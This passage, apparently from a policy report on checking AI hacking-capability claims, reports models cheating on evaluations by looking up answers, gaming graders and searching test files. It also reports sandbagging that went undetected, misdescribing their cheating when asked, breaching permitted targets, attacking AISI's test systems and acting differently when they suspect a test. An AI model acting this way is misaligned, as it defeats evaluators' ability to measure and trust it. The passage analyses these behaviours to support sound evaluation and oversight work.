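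Transcripts are less useful for detecting deliberate underperformance, because it can look like a real failure. GPT-6 Astra has already underperformed deliberately without being detected. A tester who suspects this will need deeper access to the model, such as the ability to fine-tune it.

### Successes that mislead

A success can also overstate a model's ability. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe two ways this happened in CAISI's own tests. In solution contamination, the model obtains the answer, for example by finding a write-up online. In grader gaming, it satisfies the scoring software without doing the intended task. In one CAISI hacking test, some models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw, and the scoring software counted this as a success. This happened in at least 4.8% of the logs, while models looked up answers in 0.3%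 of the logs on Cybench.

Kouremetis and colleagues, who work at the security company dreadnode, found far more cheating on Cybench. With web search available, 78 of 210 passes (37%) involved cheating. That is about 15% of all runs, some 50 times CAISI's rate. The models they tested were newer, they looked for more kinds of cheating, and they had not told the models that looking up answers was forbidden. "Cheating" may be a harsh word for looking up answers when no instruction forbids it, but an answer found that way is not evidence of hacking skill.

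Throwing out the cheated passes doesn't give the right score either. Without rules, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 challenges, 8 of them without cheating. With the three sentences about solving challenges legitimately, it passed 20, all without cheating. It had evidently looked up answers to many challenges it could solve, so 19 happened to be close to its real ability and 8 was far too low. If a model couldn't have solved those challenges, a score of 8 would have been closer. The tester can only find out which score is closer by running the challenges again with the shortcut blocked.

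Stricter instructions reduced cheating but didn't stop it. Even when threatened with automatic failure under the harshest instructions, eight models still got at least one pass by cheating. They also shifted from searching the web towards looking for answers in the test's own files. Taking the test offline prevents the web searches but not the file searches.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested for cheating attempted it at least sometimes. When asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their chains of thought often didn't mention it. AISI reads transcripts by hand before publishing its capability results, and believes no undetected cheating has inflated them. Reading transcripts takes time, and cheating can still spoil a test. AISI notes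 that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Automated checks help, but they miss some cheating and other violations. The AI judge that Kouremetis and colleagues used overlooked cheating in transcripts longer than 100 messages, so they added a keyword search and a human reviewer. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, 2026) has 30 tasks that a model can complete only by going outside its permitted targets, so every captured flag proves a violation. A judge reading the transcripts of eight models still found another 331 violations in runs that the flag check had missed.

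Whether a violation invalidates a success depends on the claim being tested. A company hiring a penetration tester needs one that stays within the agreed limits. But a model that breaks into a neighbouring machine has still shown an ability that is dangerous in the hands of a criminal, who has no such limits, even if it isn't the ability the test was meant to measure.

Testers' mistakes can distort results in either direction. The router error in Zero Energy gave the models a head start. AISI also once ran a challenge that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, so a failure would have shown nothing about the model's ability. The model instead tried to break into AISI's testing systems from an outside server.

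Finally, a model may behave differently if it thinks it is in a test. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) relays an account of incidents in which models responded differently after seeing signs that their targets were real, but these were not controlled comparisons. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI asked models in simulated tests whether the software maintainer they were targeting was real. Mythos 5 gave more invalid justifications for its answers than any other model. A model that succeeds against a target it believes is simulated has still shown the skill, but its success is poor evidence of how it would behave outside the test.

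### A worked verdict

Suppose a developer announces that its model, Heron, "can take over a well-defended company network without human help, nine times out of ten, and without being noticed".

A third-party tester receives Heron's release checkpoint with its safeguards off. The tester uses the same harness and 100-million-token budget that the developer used for its claim, so the developer can't blame a low score on poor elicitation. The target is a simulated network with automated protection but no security team and no internet access. Heron retrieves the secret in 14 of 20 runs. The transcripts show that in one of those 14, Heron read the secret from a log file that the test software had left behind. The tester counts that run as a failure, which leaves 13 successes in 20 runs, or 65%, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 41% to 85%.

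| Part of the claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| "without human help" | 13 clean successes with nobody intervening | Supported |
| "a well-defended company network" | One simulated network, offline, safeguards off | Supported under stated conditions |
| "nine times out of ten" | 13 of 20, interval 41% to 85% | Contradicted |
| "without being noticed" | Nobody was watching the network | Untested |

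The third verdict doesn't depend on how the tester treats the disputed run. Counting it as a success gives an upper end of 88%, and leaving it out gives 87%, both below 90%. Heron may reach 90% with 300 million tokens, as the developer might reply, but that is a new claim and needs new runs.

The second verdict is useful only if the tester also publishes the test conditions: the checkpoint, the state of the safeguards, the harness, the budget, the number of runs, any runs excluded and why, and which defences the network had. Someone who runs a network with a security team could then see that the test doesn't settle whether the claim holds for their network. To test the fourth part of the claim, the tester would have to put defenders on the network and record when, if ever, they noticed Heron.

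## Checking a claim after it is published

Heron's tester had the developer's own checkpoint and harness, but most people who want to check a published claim have neither. Replication normally means repeating an experiment with the same materials, but a closed model is available only on its developer's terms, and the developer can change or withdraw it at any time. Outsiders can still try to rerun the developer's test, run a new test of the same ability, or check what the model produced, such as the software flaws it reported.

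| What the outsider does | What they need | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the developer's test | The same checkpoint, harness, tasks, budget and safeguard settings, plus logs of the original runs | The developer reported its result accurately |
| Runs a new test of the same ability | The checkpoint the claim is about, and a test of similar difficulty | The ability extends beyond the developer's own test |
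| Checks the outputs | Flaws the developer has disclosed or committed to in advance | The reported flaws are real |

Rerunning the developer's test repeats any mistakes in it. If the test answers were in the model's training data, for example, the model will score well the second time too. A new test avoids this problem, but if its result differs, the claim may be wrong or the two tests may measure different things. Outsiders can also check the model's outputs without access to the model itself, but they see only the outputs the developer chose to report.

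*The Refutability Gap* (Mossel, 2026) discusses problems with checking claims that language models make scientific discoveries, and the same problems affect claims about hacking. Developers keep updating their models, so even the original team may be unable to repeat an experiment. To check a claim, outsiders would also need the transcripts, the failed attempts and some idea of what the same people could have done without the model.

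Mossel would require developers to publish the training code, the training data and the model itself. If a model was withheld as too dangerous, publishing it would defeat the purpose of withholding it. A more realistic standard would be a frozen checkpoint, full transcripts and a record of failures.

### Committing to a finding in advance

Publishing the details of an unfixed flaw helps attackers, but if a developer keeps them secret, the public has to take its word. Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026, when maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Mythos Preview had found. The company's technical account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), therefore included hashes of some of the findings. A hash is a short string computed from a document. Any change to the document changes the string, and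 nobody can feasibly work out the document from the string. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

Anthropic now keeps a public ledger of such hashes. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each hashed document includes the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings. A match shows that Anthropic had that exact report when it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real or serious. It doesn't confirm the stated date either, because that date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the hash. Anthropic never removes a hash, so it can't quietly drop a finding that turns out to be wrong.

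Outsiders can't check a document until the disclosure window closes, which is the time maintainers get to fix a flaw before its details become public. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws, and to 45 for the rest. The shorter window lets outsiders check sooner but gives maintainers less time.

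### Anthropic's own figures

Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that they had found thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws. Human reviewers had examined 198 reports by then, and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and to within one level in 98%. Tom's Hardware objected that Anthropic had extrapolated the "thousands" from these 198.

The main problem with the sample is that Anthropic sent its most severe findings to the reviewers, so the agreement may not carry over to the others. The reviewers were also Anthropic's contractors. If the 198 reports had been a random sample, the 95% interval for exact agreement would be roughly 84% to 93%, which is precise enough for a claim about "thousands".

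The company has since published running totals. The May figures below come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the November figures from Anthropic's dashboard.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
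| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The November totals include findings by other Claude models, so they do not measure Mythos Preview's findings alone. The outside firms Anthropic engaged had reviewed only 17% of the candidates. Because Anthropic prioritises severe findings for review, the 94.2% validity rate among reviewed candidates does not reliably predict the rate among the other 31,590. The definition of "valid" is also generous, since it includes any real bug, even one that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

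Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without the firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that the company does not have enough people to validate its findings. This shortage partly explains why there are far fewer patches than candidates, so the gap doesn't show that most candidates are false. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact than the number of valid findings, though a slow one.

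### What users of the model found

The maintainers of curl are unusually useful witnesses because they don't sell security products. Their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the first scan of curl with Mythos Preview in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (daniel.haxx.se, May 2026). Stenberg had been promised access to the model but never received it, so somebody else ran the scan and sent him a report. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as a vulnerability, with low severity. Three of the others were shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the last was a bug that didn't affect security.

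Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos Preview had been mainly marketing. But three other AI tools had already searched curl, prompting 200 to 300 bug fixes within about ten months, and Stenberg acknowledges that those tools had easier bugs to find. A fair comparison would run every tool on the same version of curl, from before any of them had searched it.

Curl's second experience came in November, when OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects, sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one batch. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the team confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong, with a proposed fix that would have created the flaw it described.

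Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only five (11%) identified a vulnerability. Stenberg considers the reports high in quality but thinks they use the label "vulnerability" far too readily. Curl had also become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability, and Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 as low severity. Stenberg doesn't know which model produced the reports, so this batch is better evidence about Anthropic's service than about Mythos Preview.

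Companies with a commercial interest were more positive, though not uniformly. Palo Alto Networks is a Glasswing partner and sells security products. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, the company reported finding 75 bugs with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. About 30% of the models' findings were false positives, though the rate fell as the company taught them about its systems. The 30% covers Mythos, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5-Cyber together, so it isn't Mythos Preview's error rate, but it suggests what a skilled team can expect before adapting such models to its own code.

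XBOW, a startup that sells AI-powered penetration testing and had early access to the model, called it "extremely powerful for source code audits". XBOW was less impressed by the model's ability to validate exploits, and found that the model sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings. XBOW's business depends on adding a harness and expertise to models like this one, so it has a reason to point out what the model can't do alone. Still, its complaint about overstatement matches curl's experience.

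Epoch AI reports that Mozilla, another Glasswing partner, praised Mythos Preview but noted that the model had not found any new classes of flaw. Cloudflare, also a partner, saw few false positives. The difference from Palo Alto Networks' 30% false-positive rate may come from the kind of flaw each company was looking for. Carlini and colleagues searched mainly for memory errors, partly because an automatic tool can confirm that they are real. Many other flaws, such as mistakes in who is allowed to do what, cannot be checked as easily.

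### The argument over fixes

VulnCheck, a company that sells data about vulnerabilities, has provided the most persistent outside check. In April, it could credit Anthropic's researchers with 40 CVEs (entries in the public catalogue of known flaws), only one of which explicitly mentioned Glasswing. By 9 November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) put the total at 442, about 0.5% of all CVEs published this year, and reported that attackers were known to have used two of them.

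VulnCheck also counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, only 15 more than in September, although the total number of findings had grown by nearly 12,000. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment by publication.

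*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains how the dashboard's figure of 629 patches fits with VulnCheck's lower count. The 629 are flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. Of these, 217 have the status "fixed" in the ledger. The share of reported flaws with a fix is about 12% on the dashboard's count and 4% on VulnCheck's. The dashboard's count is the better measure of how many flaws maintainers have fixed, but on either count most reported flaws have no known patch. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI-assisted bug-finding project and so is not wholly disinterested.

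VulnCheck and Anthropic also seem to mean different things by "duplicate". The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months, which VulnCheck took as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. But Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a repeat of another of its own findings. The rise is therefore poor evidence about whether others found the flaws first, but it does cast doubt on the headline total. Duplicates make up 1,654 of the 7,349 ledger entries, or 23%. If repeats are equally common among all 37,966 candidates, about 8,500 of the candidates are repeats.

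Other people had already found some of the flaws that Anthropic reported. In June, VulnCheck found ledger entries where the patch was older than Anthropic's report. AISLE, a security startup, had found and fixed one flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

VulnCheck's point that attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws is weaker than it sounds, because researchers report flaws privately so that maintainers can fix them before attackers learn of them. If this works, attackers will use few of the flaws. The count of 442 also excludes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found in their own products and fixed without crediting Anthropic.

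Severity is a more serious problem for Anthropic. Cornelißen mentions an analysis, quoted by VulnCheck, in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic's contractors had mostly agreed with Claude. Maintainers know how people use their software and whether an attacker could realistically reach the flaw, so their ratings are probably better evidence of danger, but they may have reason to play down flaws in their own work.

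### Missing comparisons and error rates

flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* criticised Anthropic's system card for omitting a count of previously unknown flaws, a list of CVEs, a breakdown by severity and a false-positive rate. This criticism was fair in April. The dashboard has since provided most of this information, but its error rate covers only the findings that the outside firms reviewed.

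The complaint that Anthropic made no comparisons is less fair. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 the same flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. They also ran several models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, and used a five-level scale to grade the worst crash each model could cause. Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never went higher.

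Tom's Hardware contrasted the ten with the "thousands" of severe flaws in Anthropic's announcement. The two figures don't conflict, because the ten come from a benchmark with a single run at each entry point and the thousands come from a separate, much larger search. A month later, a follow-up, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), called Mythos Preview "a step-change over previous frontier models".

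All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, and it is much stronger on exploiting flaws than on finding them. Epoch AI found that the number of published high- and critical-severity flaws at 21 large technology organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with both the model's release and up to $100 million in usage credits from Anthropic. Someone would have to give an older model the same budget on the same code to separate these two possible causes.

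Carlini and colleagues spent less than $20,000 on about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash a machine remotely, and had several dozen other findings. Nobody has published what a good human team would have found for the same money.

### Why rediscovering a flaw is easier than finding it

Some outsiders tried to test the claim by asking whether weaker models could find the same flaws. Epoch AI reports that AISLE claims even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. If small models could have found them unaided, Mythos Preview would be much less special than Anthropic suggested.

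Recognising a flaw is much easier, however, if the tester already knows where it is. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues note that this figure makes sense only "with full hindsight", because nobody knew beforehand which of the 1,000 runs would succeed. A rediscovery study that shows a model the right piece of code avoids the need for the other 999 runs.

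Testing a model only on flawed files hides the problem of false alarms. Suppose a small model correctly flags 80% of flawed files, but also flags 5% of harmless ones. Given ten flawed files, it would catch eight and appear to perform well. In a project with 10,000 files, ten of them flawed, it would still catch eight but also raise about 500 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of its reports would be correct, and somebody would have to read all of them. Once the write-up is public, there is also a risk that models tested later will have been trained on it.

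Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, measured how much of such a result comes from the harness. They wrote a program of about 550 lines, planted nine flaws in it, and searched it with a very small model that runs on an ordinary laptop. They did not test Mythos Preview or the flaws it had found. The assisted version combined the model with software that matched suspicious patterns in the code, a set of handmade inputs likely to trigger crashes, and a tool that detects memory errors, and it found all nine flaws.

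The researchers then removed the pattern matching and the handmade inputs. The autonomous version did not crash the program through any of the nine flaws, although the model pointed to two of the flawed lines. In the assisted version, the model got credit for only one flaw, which another component had already found.

The score of nine out of nine therefore doesn't prove that a tiny model can match Mythos Preview. The researchers had improved their system over five versions against these same nine flaws, and they say the score means little by itself. The difference between nine and zero is more informative because the model and the target stayed the same. It shows that nearly all of the ability came from the harness, at least for this model and this small program. A large model might need much less help, but the study didn't vary the model's size.

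A fairer rediscovery study would give each model the whole project as it was before the fix, without hints, and count the false alarms. It would use only models whose training data ended before the flaw became public. Riegler and colleagues propose a similar study as their next step, followed by a search for new flaws.

### One name, two checkpoints

Some of the disagreement about Mythos Preview arose because people were discussing different models. Epoch AI explains that the name was used for both an early internal checkpoint and the much stronger version that Glasswing partners received on 7 April. Several of the first benchmark results came from the early checkpoint, which was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Commentators who concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special were right about that checkpoint, but not about the version Anthropic had given to its partners.

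Epoch AI attributes AISI's three completed runs of Cooling Tower, published in May, to the version that partners had received in April. If so, the weaker results AISI published in April must have come from the early checkpoint. A reader who went by publication dates could easily think that Anthropic had improved the model between the two tests, when partners already had the stronger version in April.

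The mix-up probably affected research as well. Riegler and colleagues argue that restricting one model gains little time, citing AISI's near-identical expert-tier scores for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Those scores date from 30 April, before AISI reported on the stronger version of Mythos Preview, so the comparison may well understate its lead at the time.

The two models looked even closer because both scored near the maximum on many of the tests that commentators first used. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, including newer and harder ones such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. On that index, the partners' version was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (90% interval: 1 to 5 months). Most of the benchmarks measure exploit-writing, so the index isn't conclusive evidence of how good either model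 is at finding flaws.

### The lag in academic testing

University researchers are more independent than partners and vendors, but they often test models weaker than the ones developers make claims about. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluate language models. It used Epoch AI's general capabilities index to compare each paper's models with the best one publicly available at the time of testing.

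The median gap between the models a paper tested and the best model available at the time of testing was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the much newer Claude Opus 4.5. It was growing by about 4 points a year. Because the gap is measured at the time of testing, slow publication doesn't explain it. The tested models are usually further behind by the time the paper appears.

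The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18.4% of the papers available in full say when their tests took place, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates for the rest. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was just 3.52 points. But researchers who report their dates may also be more careful to choose a current model, so the true figure could lie between 3.52 points and the overall estimate.

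Readers often can't see the problem from a paper's abstract. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that just over half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. Only 21.2% of full papers on reasoning models, which can work through a question before answering, disclose whether reasoning was turned on.

The audit covers fields such as medicine, law and coding, so it doesn't measure the lag in hacking research specifically. It also doesn't show that any particular paper reached the wrong conclusion, since a newer model might fail the same test. But a paper reporting that "AI" can't exploit some class of flaw is not a failed replication of Anthropic's claim if its researchers tested a much weaker model. A success would be more informative, because if a cheap public model can do something without an elaborate harness, a frontier model very probably can too.

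## Testing before release, and the tester's independence

Most university researchers get a model after its release, too late for their results to affect the launch. Testing it earlier requires an arrangement with the developer or a government. The main arrangements differ in who must take part, when testers get the model, who sets the test, who sees the result, and whether anyone can stop the release. The last row of the table refers to promises that six companies made at the White House in September 2026.

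| Arrangement | Must developers take part? | When testers get the model | Who sets the test | Who sees the result | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's access (UK) | No | Often shortly before release | AISI | Developer and government, and the public if AISI publishes | No |
| CAISI's agreements (US) | No | Before or after release | CAISI | Developer and government | No |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | No | Up to 30 days before trusted partners do | NSA and other agencies | Government, and others "as appropriate" | Not under the order |
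| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes for testing; outside testers only if the developer signs the code | Before release | Developer and outside tester | EU AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary | Yes |
| California's frontier AI law | Only in disclosing what outside testing it did | No rule | Developer | Public, in summary | No |
| Joint Commitment (US) | No | No published rule | Developer and its auditor | No published rule | No |

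### Voluntary access in Britain and the United States

No British law requires a developer to give AISI a model. OpenAI chose to give AISI GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, but customers used the model for two weeks before they could read AISI's results.

AISI chose the network and the goal, so OpenAI could not steer it towards an easy test. But OpenAI decided whether AISI got the model. If AISI had found something alarming, it could have warned the company and British ministers, but it could not have blocked the launch.

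CAISI has a similar arrangement. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to MeriTalk, a news site covering government technology, the agreements let the government evaluate models before release, assess them again afterwards and do related research. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers do therefore hand models over before release, but this doesn't help anyone check a capability claim unless CAISI also publishes its findings.

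The government renegotiated the two older agreements before the May announcement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the new versions reflect the commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. A new administration can therefore change what the tester works on without a change in the law.

The White House reportedly wants American authorities to test new models first, which could also delay AISI's start and use up days it needs.

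### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The order sets up a separate route for testing models with advanced hacking abilities.

Under the order, several agencies build a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities and decide how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, leads this work. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, and the two sides then choose "trusted partners" who get the model early to strengthen important systems.

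The order's 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, although news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The public may therefore have to wait much longer. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 weekdays, so the longest review under the order is about as long as the 20 business days that the European code treats as appropriate for most evaluations, though the government may get less time.

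Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the order never expressly states the purpose of the access, though press coverage suggested that officials would look for weaknesses and address them before release. That work is different from checking a developer's claim. An agency might spend the whole month using a model to find flaws in government software and never measure how the model compares with a human expert.

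The benchmark also covers only hacking, so the ability to help somebody build a biological weapon would not make a model a covered frontier model.

### The unpublished framework

The order told agencies to work out the details with developers in a voluntary framework. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that a White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was finished but gave no details. Staff from invited companies went through it at the White House the next day.

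Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the framework's details. Many observers had expected to read the framework because the order classifies only the benchmark and the threshold. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), an official responded that the administration did not have to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

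CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was unpublished on 10 September. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed questions that outsiders could not answer in *The Many Open Questions*, including whether developers may share covered models with foreign governments. There was no sign of a published version by early December.

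The known details come from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who accesses them. Officials from various parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single agency is in charge.

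Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. This reduces the risk that the government tests one checkpoint and the public gets another. But by then a company may have been using earlier versions internally for months, which is the problem Apollo Research complained about. The framework may partly address this by limiting employees' access to the model during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, though the wording could also cover government employees.

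Open-weight models are exempt from the White House's vetting plan, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). These models are still behind the best closed ones, but the exemption covers models such as Kimi K3, which can sometimes take over a weakly defended network. The plan is voluntary and American, so it could hardly have compelled Kimi K3's Chinese developer to take part anyway. Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release, and AISI and CAISI do, but by then nobody can take the weights back.

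Some American developers of open models dislike the exemption because, Nolan reports, they worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, also complains that large companies have read the rules while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. A company that doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether its next model will cross it, which matters a lot if review can add a month to a launch.

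### Whether Washington can stop a release

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. Even so, on 12 June, within two weeks of the signing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described this as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

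The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that this made later cooperation voluntary "in name only", and that the controls took the models away from the public altogether. On 26 June OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

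The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank and a fierce critic of this administration, but Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, who also calls the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". Events partly support them, since OpenAI changed its launch plan when officials asked, soon after seeing what had happened to a competitor.

The two episodes are weaker evidence that testing decides what gets released. Both happened before the framework was finished, and nobody has published a test result that triggered either one. The government used export law in one case and a request in the other. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra despite rating it Critical at hacking, so even a developer's own highest rating doesn't seem to automatically stop a release.

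The think tank accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. A developer could then challenge the evidence behind a restriction, which is hard when the benchmark, the threshold and the framework are all secret.

### European and state law

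Of these arrangements, the European Union's has the strongest legal power. Its AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, and to include adversarial testing. The Act itself does not require anyone outside the company to carry out the evaluation.

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds that duty for companies that sign it. They undertake to have qualified, independent external evaluators test such a model alongside their own staff. The two main exceptions are when the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe, and when the signatory searched early but could not find a suitable evaluator. In the second case, the signatory must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

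Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act but can try to show its compliance in another way. Breaking the code is therefore not an offence in itself, though a signatory that ignored it would find it harder to argue that it had met its legal duties.

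Those duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (or €15 million, if that is more) and, in serious cases, order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers send a report on each model to the Commission's AI Office, but they don't need its approval before launching. The Commission's oversight therefore happens mostly after release, although the testing must be done beforehand.

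California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, relies on disclosure. A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also state to what extent third-party evaluators were involved, but it can comply by stating that it used none. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that provision. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in 2027, largely follows California's approach.

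### What developers promise

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company will have third parties evaluate a model's capabilities "when available and feasible", if it judges that the release warrants deeper testing. OpenAI can decide against outside evaluation by judging that the release doesn't need it, that no suitable tester is available, or that there isn't enough time, so an outsider would struggle to show that the company had broken this promise.

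OpenAI has done more than the wording requires, since AISI and Irregular both tested its Astra models. But a company can stop voluntary testing at short notice, and is most likely to do so when a competitor is about to launch.

Under the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, outside experts instead review the company's written risk reports in certain circumstances. These reviewers can find gaps in the company's reasoning that a tester who sees only the model would miss, but they may have to accept the company's test scores as given. Under either policy, the company's own leaders make the final decision about release.

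Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that on 29 September the White House obtained a more general promise, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for independent audits, internal controls on what models can do, and a board-level committee to review how the controls are working. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it.

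According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and to settle control standards and board reviews in January. The deadline makes the promise easier to check, since each company should have an auditor by New Year. It doesn't establish what the auditors may see, or whether "model safety" includes testing claims about hacking.

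In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the agreement as a path to self-regulation but acknowledges that it leaves other questions unanswered. One advantage of self-regulation here is speed. The companies went from a signed promise to a deadline for hiring auditors within about ten weeks, while Duball describes Congress as deadlocked.

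Duball also relays a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and that executives had pushed for faster testing. If so, the company already had people who could see the risk, and an auditor whom it hires, and can decline to hire again, might meet the same resistance they did.

### Who pays, and who picks the tester

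Independence is a matter of degree, and a tester can be independent of the developer without being independent of the government, or the reverse.

Auditors under the Joint Commitment will depend on the developers, who hire them and will presumably pay them. The same is usually true of commercial security firms and of external evaluators under the European code. This dependence can affect the results even if everyone acts in good faith. A developer can pick a firm with a lenient method or ask only about abilities the model lacks, and the firm knows that it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh. The public could therefore be misled even if each test is accurate.

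Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI, so they do not have this problem. But developers give them access voluntarily, and a tester that embarrasses a company might receive the next model later or not at all. There is no public evidence that either body has softened a finding for this reason. A legal duty to supply models would largely remove the temptation.

Public funding can also be too small for the job. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. It may be acting in the public interest, and it may also prefer one federal tester to a collection of state rules. A tester with few staff has to rely more on the developer's harness, results and explanations, regardless of who funds it.

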